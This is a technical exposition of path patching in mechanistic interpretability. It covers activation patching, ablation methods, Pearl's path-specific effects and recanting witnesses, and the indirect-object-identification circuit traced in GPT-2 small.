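# Path patching and treeified computational graphs as tests of claims about neural network circuits

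## Background: networks as graphs, and why replacing a component does not isolate a route

Path patching tests claims about which routes through a neural network produce a given behaviour. It is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its output. A researcher picks two inputs, such as two sentences that differ in one name, and feeds the second into the network along chosen routes while every other route carries the first. If the chosen routes do not matter for the behaviour, the output should stay roughly the same.

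In most networks, routes share parts, and a shared part can hold only one value at a time. Treeification avoids this problem by rewriting the network so that every route has its own copy of the input. The idea of an effect along selected paths comes from causal inference and predates most of the work on language models by some twenty years. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching for a language model, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths through any computation.

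### Inside a transformer

The networks in question are nearly all transformers, the architecture of today's language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. Each token starts out as a vector of numbers, its embedding, and the layers then add to this vector one after another. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), writes the stream after layer ℓ as

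h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over the layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the embedding, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the outputs of the two parts of layer k.

The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. It then applies a linear map to this average and adds the result to the stream. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one by changing its queries or keys, which determine the positions it draws on, or its values, which determine the information it moves.

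The MLP (multilayer perceptron) applies the same nonlinear function to the stream at each position and moves no information between positions. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one unbounded score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work on circuits, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

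The equation above is slightly idealised because it omits layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each part reads it. The scale depends on the whole stream, so a change in one component's output slightly changes how much all the others contribute. Barez and colleagues leave this step out because, for a fixed input, it mostly just reweights the components.

### Nodes, edges, paths and circuits

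A computational graph is a drawing of a computation in which the nodes are operations and the edges carry one node's output into another. A path is a chain of edges from the input to the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the example of a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream it reads. Written out in full, the network computes

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

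The input x appears four times on the right, once for each path. One path runs straight to the output, one passes through f₀ alone, one through f₁ alone, and one through f₀ and then f₁. The node f₀ lies on two of the four paths. Each additional layer doubles the number of paths, since a path can go through the layer or around it. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, so by this count it has 2²⁴ paths, or nearly 17 million. This count ignores the division of attention layers into heads and the movement of information between positions.

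Many different graphs can represent the same computation. A researcher can split an attention layer into its heads, a sequence of token vectors into separate positions, or an activation (a node's output on a particular input) into the sum of its average and its deviation from that average. These choices don't change what the network computes, but they change which claims the researcher can state. With only one node per attention layer, for example, the researcher cannot state that a single head matters.

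A circuit is a part of the computational graph hypothesised to be responsible for a behaviour, so it depends on the arbitrary choice of how to draw the graph. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) treat the term as operational, meaning that what counts as the circuit varies with how one defines the graph, selects the edges and measures success. They extracted circuits for a copying task from five small language models and scored each circuit twice, once keeping only the selected edges and once keeping every outgoing edge of the components involved. The looser rule raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A set of components can therefore seem to explain a behaviour well even when the selected edges do not.

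### Activation patching

The basic experiment on such a graph is activation patching, which replaces a node's output in one run with its output from another. It uses a reference input, on which the researcher wants to explain the model's behaviour, and a counterfactual input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the reference prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", and the counterfactual prompt "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one node's output with the saved value, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the node carried information that differs between the two prompts. The researcher then repeats the procedure for the next node.

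The choice of counterfactual determines what the experiment can track. The Louvre prompt changes the landmark and keeps the language. An Italian prompt about the Colosseum would change the language and keep the landmark, so it would pick out different nodes.

Reference activations can also be inserted into a run on the counterfactual input, and the two directions can give different answers. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Inserting counterfactual values at either the head or the neuron in the reference run breaks the completion. Inserting reference values into the counterfactual run restores it only at the neuron, because restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" missing. If two components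 are redundant, restoring either one in the counterfactual run restores the behaviour, while replacing only one in the reference run does not visibly impair it.

To measure the change in output, researchers mostly use one of three quantities:

- Logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here Rome minus Paris.
- KL divergence compares two whole output distributions P and Q by the sum of P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)) over all tokens t, and is zero only when they agree.
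- Loss, in this setting, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the token that really came next.

Heimersheim and Nanda favour logit difference because components add to the logits almost linearly. Probabilities are less linear, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points depending on where it started. They also warn that a patch that merely damages the network can produce a false positive by lowering the logit of the wrong answer, which improves the logit difference. KL divergence registers every deviation, including those unrelated to the task. Loss ignores how the remaining probability spreads over the wrong tokens.

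### Zero, mean, or another input's value

A transformer has no "off" setting for a component, so anyone who wants to remove one has to write some value in its place.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This deletes everything the component contributes, so it suits the question of what happens without it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses it as a deliberately aggressive test for that reason, and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal. The objection to zero ablation is that zero is an arbitrary value for the rest of the network. Later components may depend on the average output of an earlier one as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues suspected this when zero ablation gave them noisy results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) raises the same objection to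 its own zero-ablation experiments and repeats the main ones using mean outputs instead of zeros.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over some set of inputs. This keeps what is constant across the set and removes what varies, so the averaged output of a head that outputs names would still indicate a name, but not which one. The set must therefore vary in whatever the ablation is meant to remove. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name occurs twice. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved the repetition, which was part of what they wanted to remove, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead. Another weakness is that the average may be a value the component never produces, such as 0 when the output is always +1 or −1.

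Resampling ablation replaces the component's value with the one it takes on another input from the dataset. The network does produce each inserted value on some input, which tends to keep later layers closer to their normal working conditions. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give some evidence that this matters. They compared swapping the key words of a prompt for similar ones with adding random noise to the key words' embeddings. In a test of factual recall, the peak importance measured for the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise. They suspect that noise breaks the network's internal mechanisms because the resulting inputs are unlike any it has processed before. Resampling can still put the network in a state that neither input would produce, because it mixes values from two runs. It also overlooks whatever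 the two inputs share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which finds the components that distinguish the two people but misses those that represent the fact that the answer is a country.

The choice of replacement value can decide the result. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, took a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, kept only the components that an attribution method had picked out for a prediction, and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled values. Most of what the model writes at a position pushes away from the predicted token, and zeroing the rest of the network removes that opposition, so the higher survival rate with zeros has little to do with the circuit. In the converse experiment,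 which replaced only the chosen components, the prediction changed in 81, 74 and 75 percent of cases. The replacement value thus mattered far more when the experiment replaced nearly the whole network, as a test of a small circuit does. Yet *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution implicit.

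### One head, two routes

Suppose that head A feeds the output directly and also feeds a later head B, which feeds the output too. Even with a well-chosen replacement value, replacing A's output changes what travels along both routes, so it does not isolate either one.

To see the ambiguity, suppose A outputs 2 on the reference input and 0 on the counterfactual input, and B passes on what it receives from A. The networks below differ only in how the logit difference depends on A and B.

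| Logit difference | Reference value | Change if A is replaced on both routes | Change on the direct route only | Change on the route through B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| ½A + ½B | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| A − B | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 |

Activation patching gives only the middle column. It gives −2 for three networks that work differently, and it shows no effect for A − B because the two active routes cancel. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two realistic cases that look identical under activation patching. In one, B relays A's signal. In the other, A acts directly while B takes input from A and boosts or dampens the result.

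Zhang and Nanda patched one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had identified three main heads that copy the right name to the output, but this patching, with logit difference as the metric, singled out only one of them. Overlapping routes may not fully explain the result, since some heads in this model take over when others fail, but they concluded that finding the full circuit requires both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

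To isolate the direct route, *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), which examines Qwen3 models and GPT-2, patches a component and then restores all later components to their original values, so that only the component's direct effect on the output remains. In the example above, B stays at 2 while the output receives 0 from A. Isolating a longer route is more complicated, because a node in the middle of it may also belong to routes that should keep the reference input.

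### What a circuit claim asserts

Path patching tests claims that particular routes through a network suffice for a behaviour on a given dataset. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this localization and distinguish it from explaining what the parts compute. In the "Nobel Peace" example, the claim would name three connections: from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron. To test it, one feeds a counterfactual input along every other route and checks whether the model still produces "Prize". Success would support the list of connections but would not establish that the head copies "Nobel", since a head that transformed the word in some other way would pass the same test.

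Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour by input-output pairs on a particular set of inputs, so the dataset is part of the claim. On other inputs, a component may have a different role, and a route that contributed nothing may matter.

A set of components can also suffice without including every component that takes part in the computation. Suppose, adapting an example from the same paper, that five identical components vote on the answer and the majority wins. A hypothesis that names any three of them passes perfectly, because their agreement settles the vote whatever the other two do.

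## Effects along chosen paths in causal inference, 2001 to 2005

Epidemiologists and social scientists faced the problem of overlapping causal routes long before researchers began patching transformers. A drug may act on a disease directly and also cause headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, used this example to ask how much of a drug's benefit comes through each route. In a neural network, the drug corresponds to the input, the aspirin to an intermediate node, and recovery to the output.

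### Why indirect effects were hard to define

The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery between taking it and not taking it, when everything else is free to respond. To isolate the direct effect, an experimenter can give every patient the same dose of aspirin and vary only the drug. Any remaining difference in recovery cannot have come through the aspirin. This method does not work for the indirect effect, because the experimenter would have to block the direct route from drug to recovery, and that route has no variable to hold constant.

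This gap doesn't matter in a linear model, where each arrow has a fixed coefficient, the effect along a path is the product of its coefficients, and the indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. Subtraction fails when variables interact. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that, for this patient, works only with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing. If the experimenter fixes the aspirin dose at zero, the drug has no direct effect, and subtraction attributes the whole benefit to the indirect route. Fixing the aspirin at an effective dose instead makes the direct effect equal to the whole benefit, so subtraction gives an indirect effect of zero.

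The social scientist Jacques Hagenaars raised the problem of indirect effects in comments that Pearl's research blog reproduced as *Indirect effects in nonlinear models* (2000). Education, for example, affects political preference through both income and culture. In the Netherlands, income tended to push people to the right and culture to the left. Theories in the field often agree on the inputs and outputs and differ only about such mechanisms, yet nonlinear models offered no general way to separate them. Pearl had concluded in his textbook *Causality* (2000) that indirect effects lack intrinsic operational meaning, but he withdrew that view in his reply to Hagenaars.

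### Natural effects

Pearl solved this by holding the aspirin at the dose each patient would have taken without the drug, instead of prescribing one dose for everyone. Conversely, one can withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin dose they would have taken with it. Pearl called the resulting effects "natural". *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) traces their definitions to a 1992 paper by James Robins and Sander Greenland, who called them "pure".

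Let x* be the baseline treatment and x the new one. Z(x) is the value of the mediator, here the aspirin, under x, and Y(x, z) is the outcome under treatment x and mediator value z. The last column gives the value of each formula for Pearl's patient, where 1 means recovery and 0 means no recovery.

| Effect of changing x* to x | Formula for one patient | Pearl's patient |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | 1 |
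| Controlled direct, at level z | Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z) | 0 without aspirin, 1 with it |
| Natural direct | Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | 0 |
| Natural indirect | Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | 0 |

Effects for a population are averages over its patients. Recovery requires both the drug and the aspirin, so this patient's natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the total effect is 1. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change, from x back to x*. Taking the drug away from this patient while leaving the aspirin in place lowers the outcome by 1, and 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear model, reversing the change only flips the sign of the direct effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

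Definitions of the natural indirect effect vary. Steen and Vansteelandt keep the treatment at x and define the effect as Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x*)), which equals 1 for the same patient.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that activation patching in a reference run measures Pearl's natural indirect effect through the patched node.

### From one mediator to any set of paths

Pearl described natural effects in terms of disabling paths rather than fixing variables. For example, a manufacturer that removes a drug's headache side effect cuts the link from drug to headache, but patients can still get headaches for other reasons. Thinking about links made it possible to define the effect along any chosen set of paths.

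Pearl's example has a treatment X that feeds Z and W. Z also feeds W, and both Z and W feed the outcome Y. To find the effect along X → Z → W → Y alone, one cannot hold Z or W constant, since both must change for the effect to pass through. Instead one chooses what each function reads:

- Z reads the new treatment x.
- W reads the new value of Z, but the baseline treatment x*.
- Y reads the new value of W, but the baseline value of Z.

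Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, take over the general definition. In a causal graph, each variable is a function of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and of background factors u, which stand for everything about the individual that the model leaves out. The researcher selects a set g of edges. Each function f then becomes

f_g(selected parents, u) = f(selected parents, unselected parents at their baseline values, u),

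where the baseline values are those the unselected parents take under x* in the original model. The path-specific effect is the total effect of changing x* to x in this modified model. An unselected edge is "blocked" in the sense that it keeps transmitting its baseline value. It does not transmit zero.

The definition applies to any set of edges. Pearl had left open when researchers could calculate the resulting effect from data, and remarked that they could not do so for X → Z → W → Y, even under favourable assumptions.

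### The AZT example

Avin and colleagues answered the question with a hypothetical study of AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which leads patients to take antibiotics, and headaches, which lead them to take painkillers. All five variables affect survival directly except headaches, which affect it only through painkillers.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how patients on AZT would fare if the painkillers acted on survival as they would have without AZT. This means blocking the edge from painkillers to survival. Since painkillers affect nothing else in the graph, blocking the edge from headaches to painkillers has the same result. Headaches in turn affect nothing but painkillers, so the block can move up once more, to the edge from AZT to headaches. The question is now what would happen if AZT caused no headaches, and every variable needs only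 one value. With a for treatment, a* for no treatment, H for headaches and S for survival, the answer is

Pr(S = s) = Σ_h Pr(S(a, h) = s) · Pr(H(a*) = h).

Each factor comes from an experiment that is possible at least in principle. One group receives AZT with headaches set to h. Another group receives no AZT, and the researcher records their headaches.

Now block the edge from antibiotics to survival instead. The block can move up to the edge from pneumonia to antibiotics, but no further, because pneumonia also affects survival directly and that edge is open. Survival must respond to pneumonia as it is with AZT and to antibiotics as they would be without AZT, and those depend on pneumonia without AZT. Writing P for pneumonia and B for antibiotics, the formula becomes

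Pr(S = s) = Σ_{b, p, p′} Pr(S(a, b, p) = s) · Pr(B(p′) = b) · Pr(P(a) = p and P(a*) = p′).

The last factor is the proportion of patients who would have pneumonia status p with AZT and p′ without it. Nobody can observe both statuses for the same patient.

Avin and colleagues call pneumonia in this example a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it behaves along one path as if the patient had received AZT and along another as if the patient had not. In general, a recanting witness is any node, other than the treatment, that has an open path from the treatment and both an open path and a blocked path to the outcome. Their proof moves the blocks upstream toward the treatment. Whenever all the edges out of a node are blocked, one can block the edges into it instead, and a block that lies entirely behind other blocks is redundant. If every block ends up on an edge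 leaving the treatment, experiments can identify the effect, provided that the background factors of different variables are independent. If a block cannot be moved that far, there is a recanting witness, and no combination of experiments on the variables in the graph can identify the effect.

### Two populations that no experiment can tell apart

The impossibility proof uses a small construction, described here in terms of AZT and pneumonia. There are two populations, each with equal numbers of three types of patient.

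| Type | Population 1, without AZT | Population 1, with AZT | Population 2, without AZT | Population 2, with AZT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pneumonia | Healthy | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| 2 | Healthy | Pneumonia | Healthy | Pneumonia |
| 3 | Healthy | Pneumonia | Healthy | Healthy |

In both populations, a third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT, so every trial gives the same result in both. But AZT changes the outcome for everyone in population 1 and only for a third of population 2.

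The difference changes the path-specific effect. Suppose for simplicity that patients take antibiotics exactly when they have pneumonia, that antibiotics always cure it, and that untreated pneumonia is always fatal. If everyone receives AZT but only the antibiotics they would have taken without it, two thirds of the patients die in population 1 (types 2 and 3) and one third in population 2 (type 2 only). A researcher with unlimited experimental data would still not know which figure was right.

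Avin and colleagues mention that linear models don't have this problem. When effects only add up, the average outcome depends on the average of each variable, and it doesn't matter which individuals would have had pneumonia in both situations.

The workshop notes *Types of path-specific causal mediation effects* describe a later workaround, "recanting twins", which defines a different effect by replacing one of the witness's two values with a random draw from the distribution of that value among similar people. In the example, each patient on AZT would receive antibiotics with probability one third, whatever their own type, and four ninths would die in either population. Experiments can establish that figure, but it is not the true path-specific result for either population, and effects defined this way sum to the total effect only when a remainder is added.

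### The objection that nobody can test such effects on people

Even without a recanting witness, natural effects combine two situations that cannot both occur. To observe how a patient would do on the drug while taking the aspirin they would have taken without it, one would have to withhold the drug, record the aspirin, and then start again with the same patient in the same condition. Since this is impossible, researchers assume cross-world independence, which means that the mediator value a person would have under one treatment carries no information about how that person would respond under the other. Steen and Vansteelandt stress that no study design can verify or guarantee this assumption.

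*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) gives an example in which the assumption fails but the failure cannot be detected from the data. The example involves ivermectin, a drug against river blindness. In a trial, researchers assign the drug at random, and participants can visit a clinic that treats a harmful side effect. Outside the trial, people choose whether to take the drug, and they have no clinic. Some people are keener on medical care than others. In the trial, keenness affects who accepts treatment at the clinic but not who gets the drug. Outside it, keenness affects who takes the drug, but there is no clinic treatment for it to affect. Keenness therefore distorts neither set of results.

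The natural direct effect, however, depends on how people would fare if they had the clinic but chose the drug as they do outside the trial. Keenness would then influence both the drug and the clinic treatment. The usual formula combines the two sets of results as if they were unrelated, so it can give the wrong answer. An experiment that randomised both trial membership and the drug would not reveal the problem.

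Robins and colleagues propose defining effects through interventions that someone could carry out. In the ivermectin case, one could open a clinic for people outside the trial. More generally, they divide the treatment into components that act along different routes. For instance, smoking exposes people to nicotine and to other substances. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances do not affect blood pressure. Then the outcome of smoking with a non-smoker's blood pressure is the same as the outcome of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes. If nothing unmeasured influences both blood pressure and heart attacks, researchers can predict this outcome from existing data on smokers and quitters, and a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes can prove the prediction wrong.

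The general version splits the treatment into components, one for each edge leaving it. Every path-specific effect without a recanting witness then corresponds to an ordinary experiment on the components. A recanting witness remains an obstacle, because splitting AZT into components still leaves each patient with a single pneumonia status, which affects both survival and the use of antibiotics.

### Why a neural network is different

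The AZT case is difficult because the patients' background factors are unknown and each patient can go through only one version of events. Neural networks have neither limitation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes them as complete causal graphs that fully explain how an input becomes an output. A researcher can read off every function and run the network on both the reference input and the counterfactual input from exactly the same starting point, which gives both values of every node. The equivalent for patients would be knowing each person's row in the table above.

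A neural network can still contain a recanting witness, but the researcher can compute it twice. In the earlier example, head A feeds the output both directly and through head B. To measure the effect through B alone, the researcher gives B the counterfactual value of A and gives the output A's reference value directly. This requires no estimation or independence assumptions.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect. The paths selected in Pearl's sense, which receive the new input, are the ones labelled unimportant in a path-patching hypothesis. Treeification copies the shared nodes so that they can be computed twice. Transformers require this copying constantly because, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the residual stream carries information around every component,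 which creates the recanting-witness structure throughout the model.

Researchers can compute the number exactly and still disagree about what it describes. In the earlier case where the logit difference is A − B and the two routes cancel, patching either route alone changes the output. One can take this as evidence that both routes are active. One can also object that B always copies A when the network runs normally, so both experiments describe a state that the network never enters. The objection is stronger if a later component responds only when A and B differ, because that component would be inactive on every real input and would affect the output only during the experiment.

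Mixed states of this kind are a practical concern. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined a wide range of intervention methods and found that the altered representations often differ from those the network produces naturally. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes up their distinction between harmless and pernicious divergence. Divergence is harmless if later computation does not depend on the directions in which the representation has moved, and pernicious if the change activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model never otherwise uses. In the pernicious case, a successful intervention is no evidence about the model's natural mechanism, even though every value in the calculation is correct.

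## The first path patching: tracing a name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, 2022

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, like aspirin in Pearl's example, and asked how much of a model's gender bias passes through each. In their example, the model gives "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she" after "The nurse said that". With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rises to about 13. To measure the natural indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to its "man" value, and recorded the change in the ratio. For the natural direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" in the prompt and kept the neuron at its "nurse" value.

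On sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, changing only 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all of them. Neurons depended more on one another. The effects of changing them separately added up to 4.0, while changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3.

Like activation patching in general, this method does not separate the routes that lead out of a component. The neuron results may show this problem. Some effects continued at the same neuron index from one layer to the next, which would happen if the residual stream carried a single signal past several layers. Measuring one neuron at a time can't show whether the neurons in later layers contribute anything new. Vig and colleagues named the path-specific effects described by Avin and colleagues as a promising next step.

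### The task

Wang and colleagues first used path patching in 2022 to study how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a list of 20. They called this distribution p_IOI. A second distribution, p_ABC, uses the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". For path patching, they used a sentence from p_IOI as the reference input and the corresponding sentence from p_ABC as the counterfactual input, which keeps the grammar but removes the original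 names and the repetition of one of them.

Across 100,000 sentences from p_IOI, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average. The model preferred the correct name in 99.3 percent of cases and gave it an average probability of 49 percent. These averages hide failures on particular names. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) tested the model on all 9 million sentences that fit one of the two name orders and found that it failed for a noticeable fraction of the names, including Lisa.

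### The four passes

Each path-patching experiment has a sender, which is one attention head, and one or more receivers. A receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The procedure runs the model four times:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and save all activations.
2. Run it on the reference input and save all activations.
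3. Run it on the reference input again, with the sender's output set to its counterfactual value and the output of every other head held at its reference value. Let the MLPs and layer normalisations recompute. Save the value that each receiver would now take.
4. Run it on the reference input once more, inserting the saved values at the receivers. Let everything else compute as usual, including all the heads that come after the receivers.

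The result is the change in logit difference from the unmodified model to the fourth pass, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences. A large drop means that the connection from sender to receivers matters for the task.

In the earlier example, head A outputs 2 on the reference input and 0 on the counterfactual input, and it affects the model's output both directly and through head B. With A as the sender and B's input as the receiver, the third pass saves 0 for B's input. In the fourth pass, A is back at 2, so the direct route carries the reference value while B receives 0. If the receiver is instead the final residual stream, the output receives 0 from A and 2 from B in the third pass, which isolates the direct route. The fourth pass is then redundant because no layers follow.

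Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, count four forward passes for each connection tested, but researchers can reuse the first two for every sender on the same pair of sentences.

### Which paths carry the counterfactual input

Wang and colleagues counted a route from sender to receiver as direct if it passed through no other attention head. It could run straight along the residual stream or pass through any of the MLPs in between. Two MLPs lie between a head in layer 7 and the query of a head in layer 9, and a route can go through or around each, so the "direct" connection consists of four routes. All four are included because, in the third pass, the MLPs respond to the sender's new value and the other heads do not.

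Only attention moves information between tokens, and the third pass holds the other heads fixed, so a change to the sender's output at one position stays at that position until it reaches a receiver. Each experiment must therefore specify the position in the sentence where it changes the sender's output.

Before the sender, every path changes. The sender's new value comes from a complete run on the counterfactual input, so every path from the input to the sender carries that input. After a receiver, the change can spread through any later component. With a single receiver, the paths that carry the counterfactual input are thus exactly those that

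- pass through the sender,
- go from there to the receiver without meeting another head, and
- continue to the output by any route.

All other paths carry the reference input.

Even a simple experiment, with a head in layer 9 as the sender and the final residual stream as the receiver, changes about two million paths. This uses the earlier coarse count, which treats each attention layer as one node. The nine attention layers and nine MLPs before the head give 2¹⁸ paths into it, and the three MLPs after it give 2³ direct routes out, for a total of 2²¹. Brunello and colleagues object to path patching because it changes a whole set of paths that share a connection. Their method scores one complete path at a time. On the same task, it recovered 97.5 percent of the components in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but only 47.6 percent of the connections.

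Letting the MLPs recompute also means that the sender's measured effect includes whatever the MLPs do to its signal. Wang and colleagues left MLPs out of the circuit and did not study them closely. Knocking out most of the MLPs one at a time did little harm, but knocking out all except the first together reduced the average logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name on average. The circuit is therefore a claim about attention heads in a network whose MLPs are all working.

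### When one receiver feeds another

When there are several receivers, the third pass calculates each saved value separately, holding the other receivers' outputs at their reference values. This matters if one receiver's output feeds into another.

Suppose the sender outputs 2 on the reference input and 0 on the counterfactual input. The first receiver copies the sender's output, and the second reads the sum of the sender's and first receiver's outputs. The second receiver therefore reads 2 + 2 = 4 on the reference input, and would read 0 if the change reached it by both routes. But the third pass holds the first receiver's output at 2, so the saved value for the second is 0 + 2 = 2. In the fourth pass, the first receiver does output 0, but the procedure overwrites the second receiver's input with the saved 2, so the change that should have passed from the first receiver to the second is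 lost.

The path from the sender through the first receiver to the second therefore carries the reference input, even though the experiment patches its first connection. With several receivers, a path carries the counterfactual input only if it goes directly from the sender to a receiver and then reaches the output without entering another receiver.

One experiment in the study used the queries of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as receivers (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero). The outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 can affect the query of 10.0, but the procedure leaves out any change that reaches the query through them. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that path patching ignores such interactions within a group of heads. For some later experiments they went back to activation patching, replacing the heads' whole outputs and letting everything after them respond.

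### Tracing the circuit backward

Wang and colleagues began at the logits and worked backward. They tested every head as a sender, picked those with large effects, and used those heads' inputs as the next receivers. The positions in the table refer to the sentence about Mary and John, and the "last token" is the final "to".

| Receiver | Where the sender writes | Heads found | What they attend to |
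|---|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | Last token | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (for the correct name); 10.7, 11.10 (against it) | Mainly "Mary" |
| Queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | Last token | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Second "John" |
| Values of 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | Second "John" | 0.1, 3.0 | First "John" |
| Same values | Second "John" | 5.5, 6.9 | "went", the token after the first "John" |
| Keys of the induction heads, such as 5.5 and 6.9 | "went" | 2.2, 4.11 | The previous token, "John" |

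Wang and colleagues needed further experiments at each step to find out what the heads do. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which they called name movers, gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether these heads copy what they attend to, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

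Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower the names' logits, so patching them increased the logit difference. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they reduce the model's loss when it makes confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found a more general role for 10.7. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. When they removed everything the head does except this, 76.9 percent of its effect on ordinary text remained.

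Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", which depends on their queries and keys. They reasoned that the keys at "Mary" probably contain little about the task, because the name comes so early in the sentence, so they looked for heads that influence the queries and found four. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so they named the four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

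Each measured effect combines that of the connection with the later heads' response to it, because the fourth pass also recomputes the negative name movers. If the new queries make heads 9.6 and 9.9 write less of "Mary", head 10.7 has less to suppress, which offsets part of the drop.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so Wang and colleagues looked next for heads that write useful information there. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. These induction heads rely on heads 2.2 and 4.11, which record at "went" that the previous token was "John".

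Two kinds of information could steer the name movers away from John: the name itself, or the position of its first occurrence. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were altered. The resulting logit difference was approximately

2.31 · P + 0.99 · T.

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. T is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the reversed signal. Position therefore mattered more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

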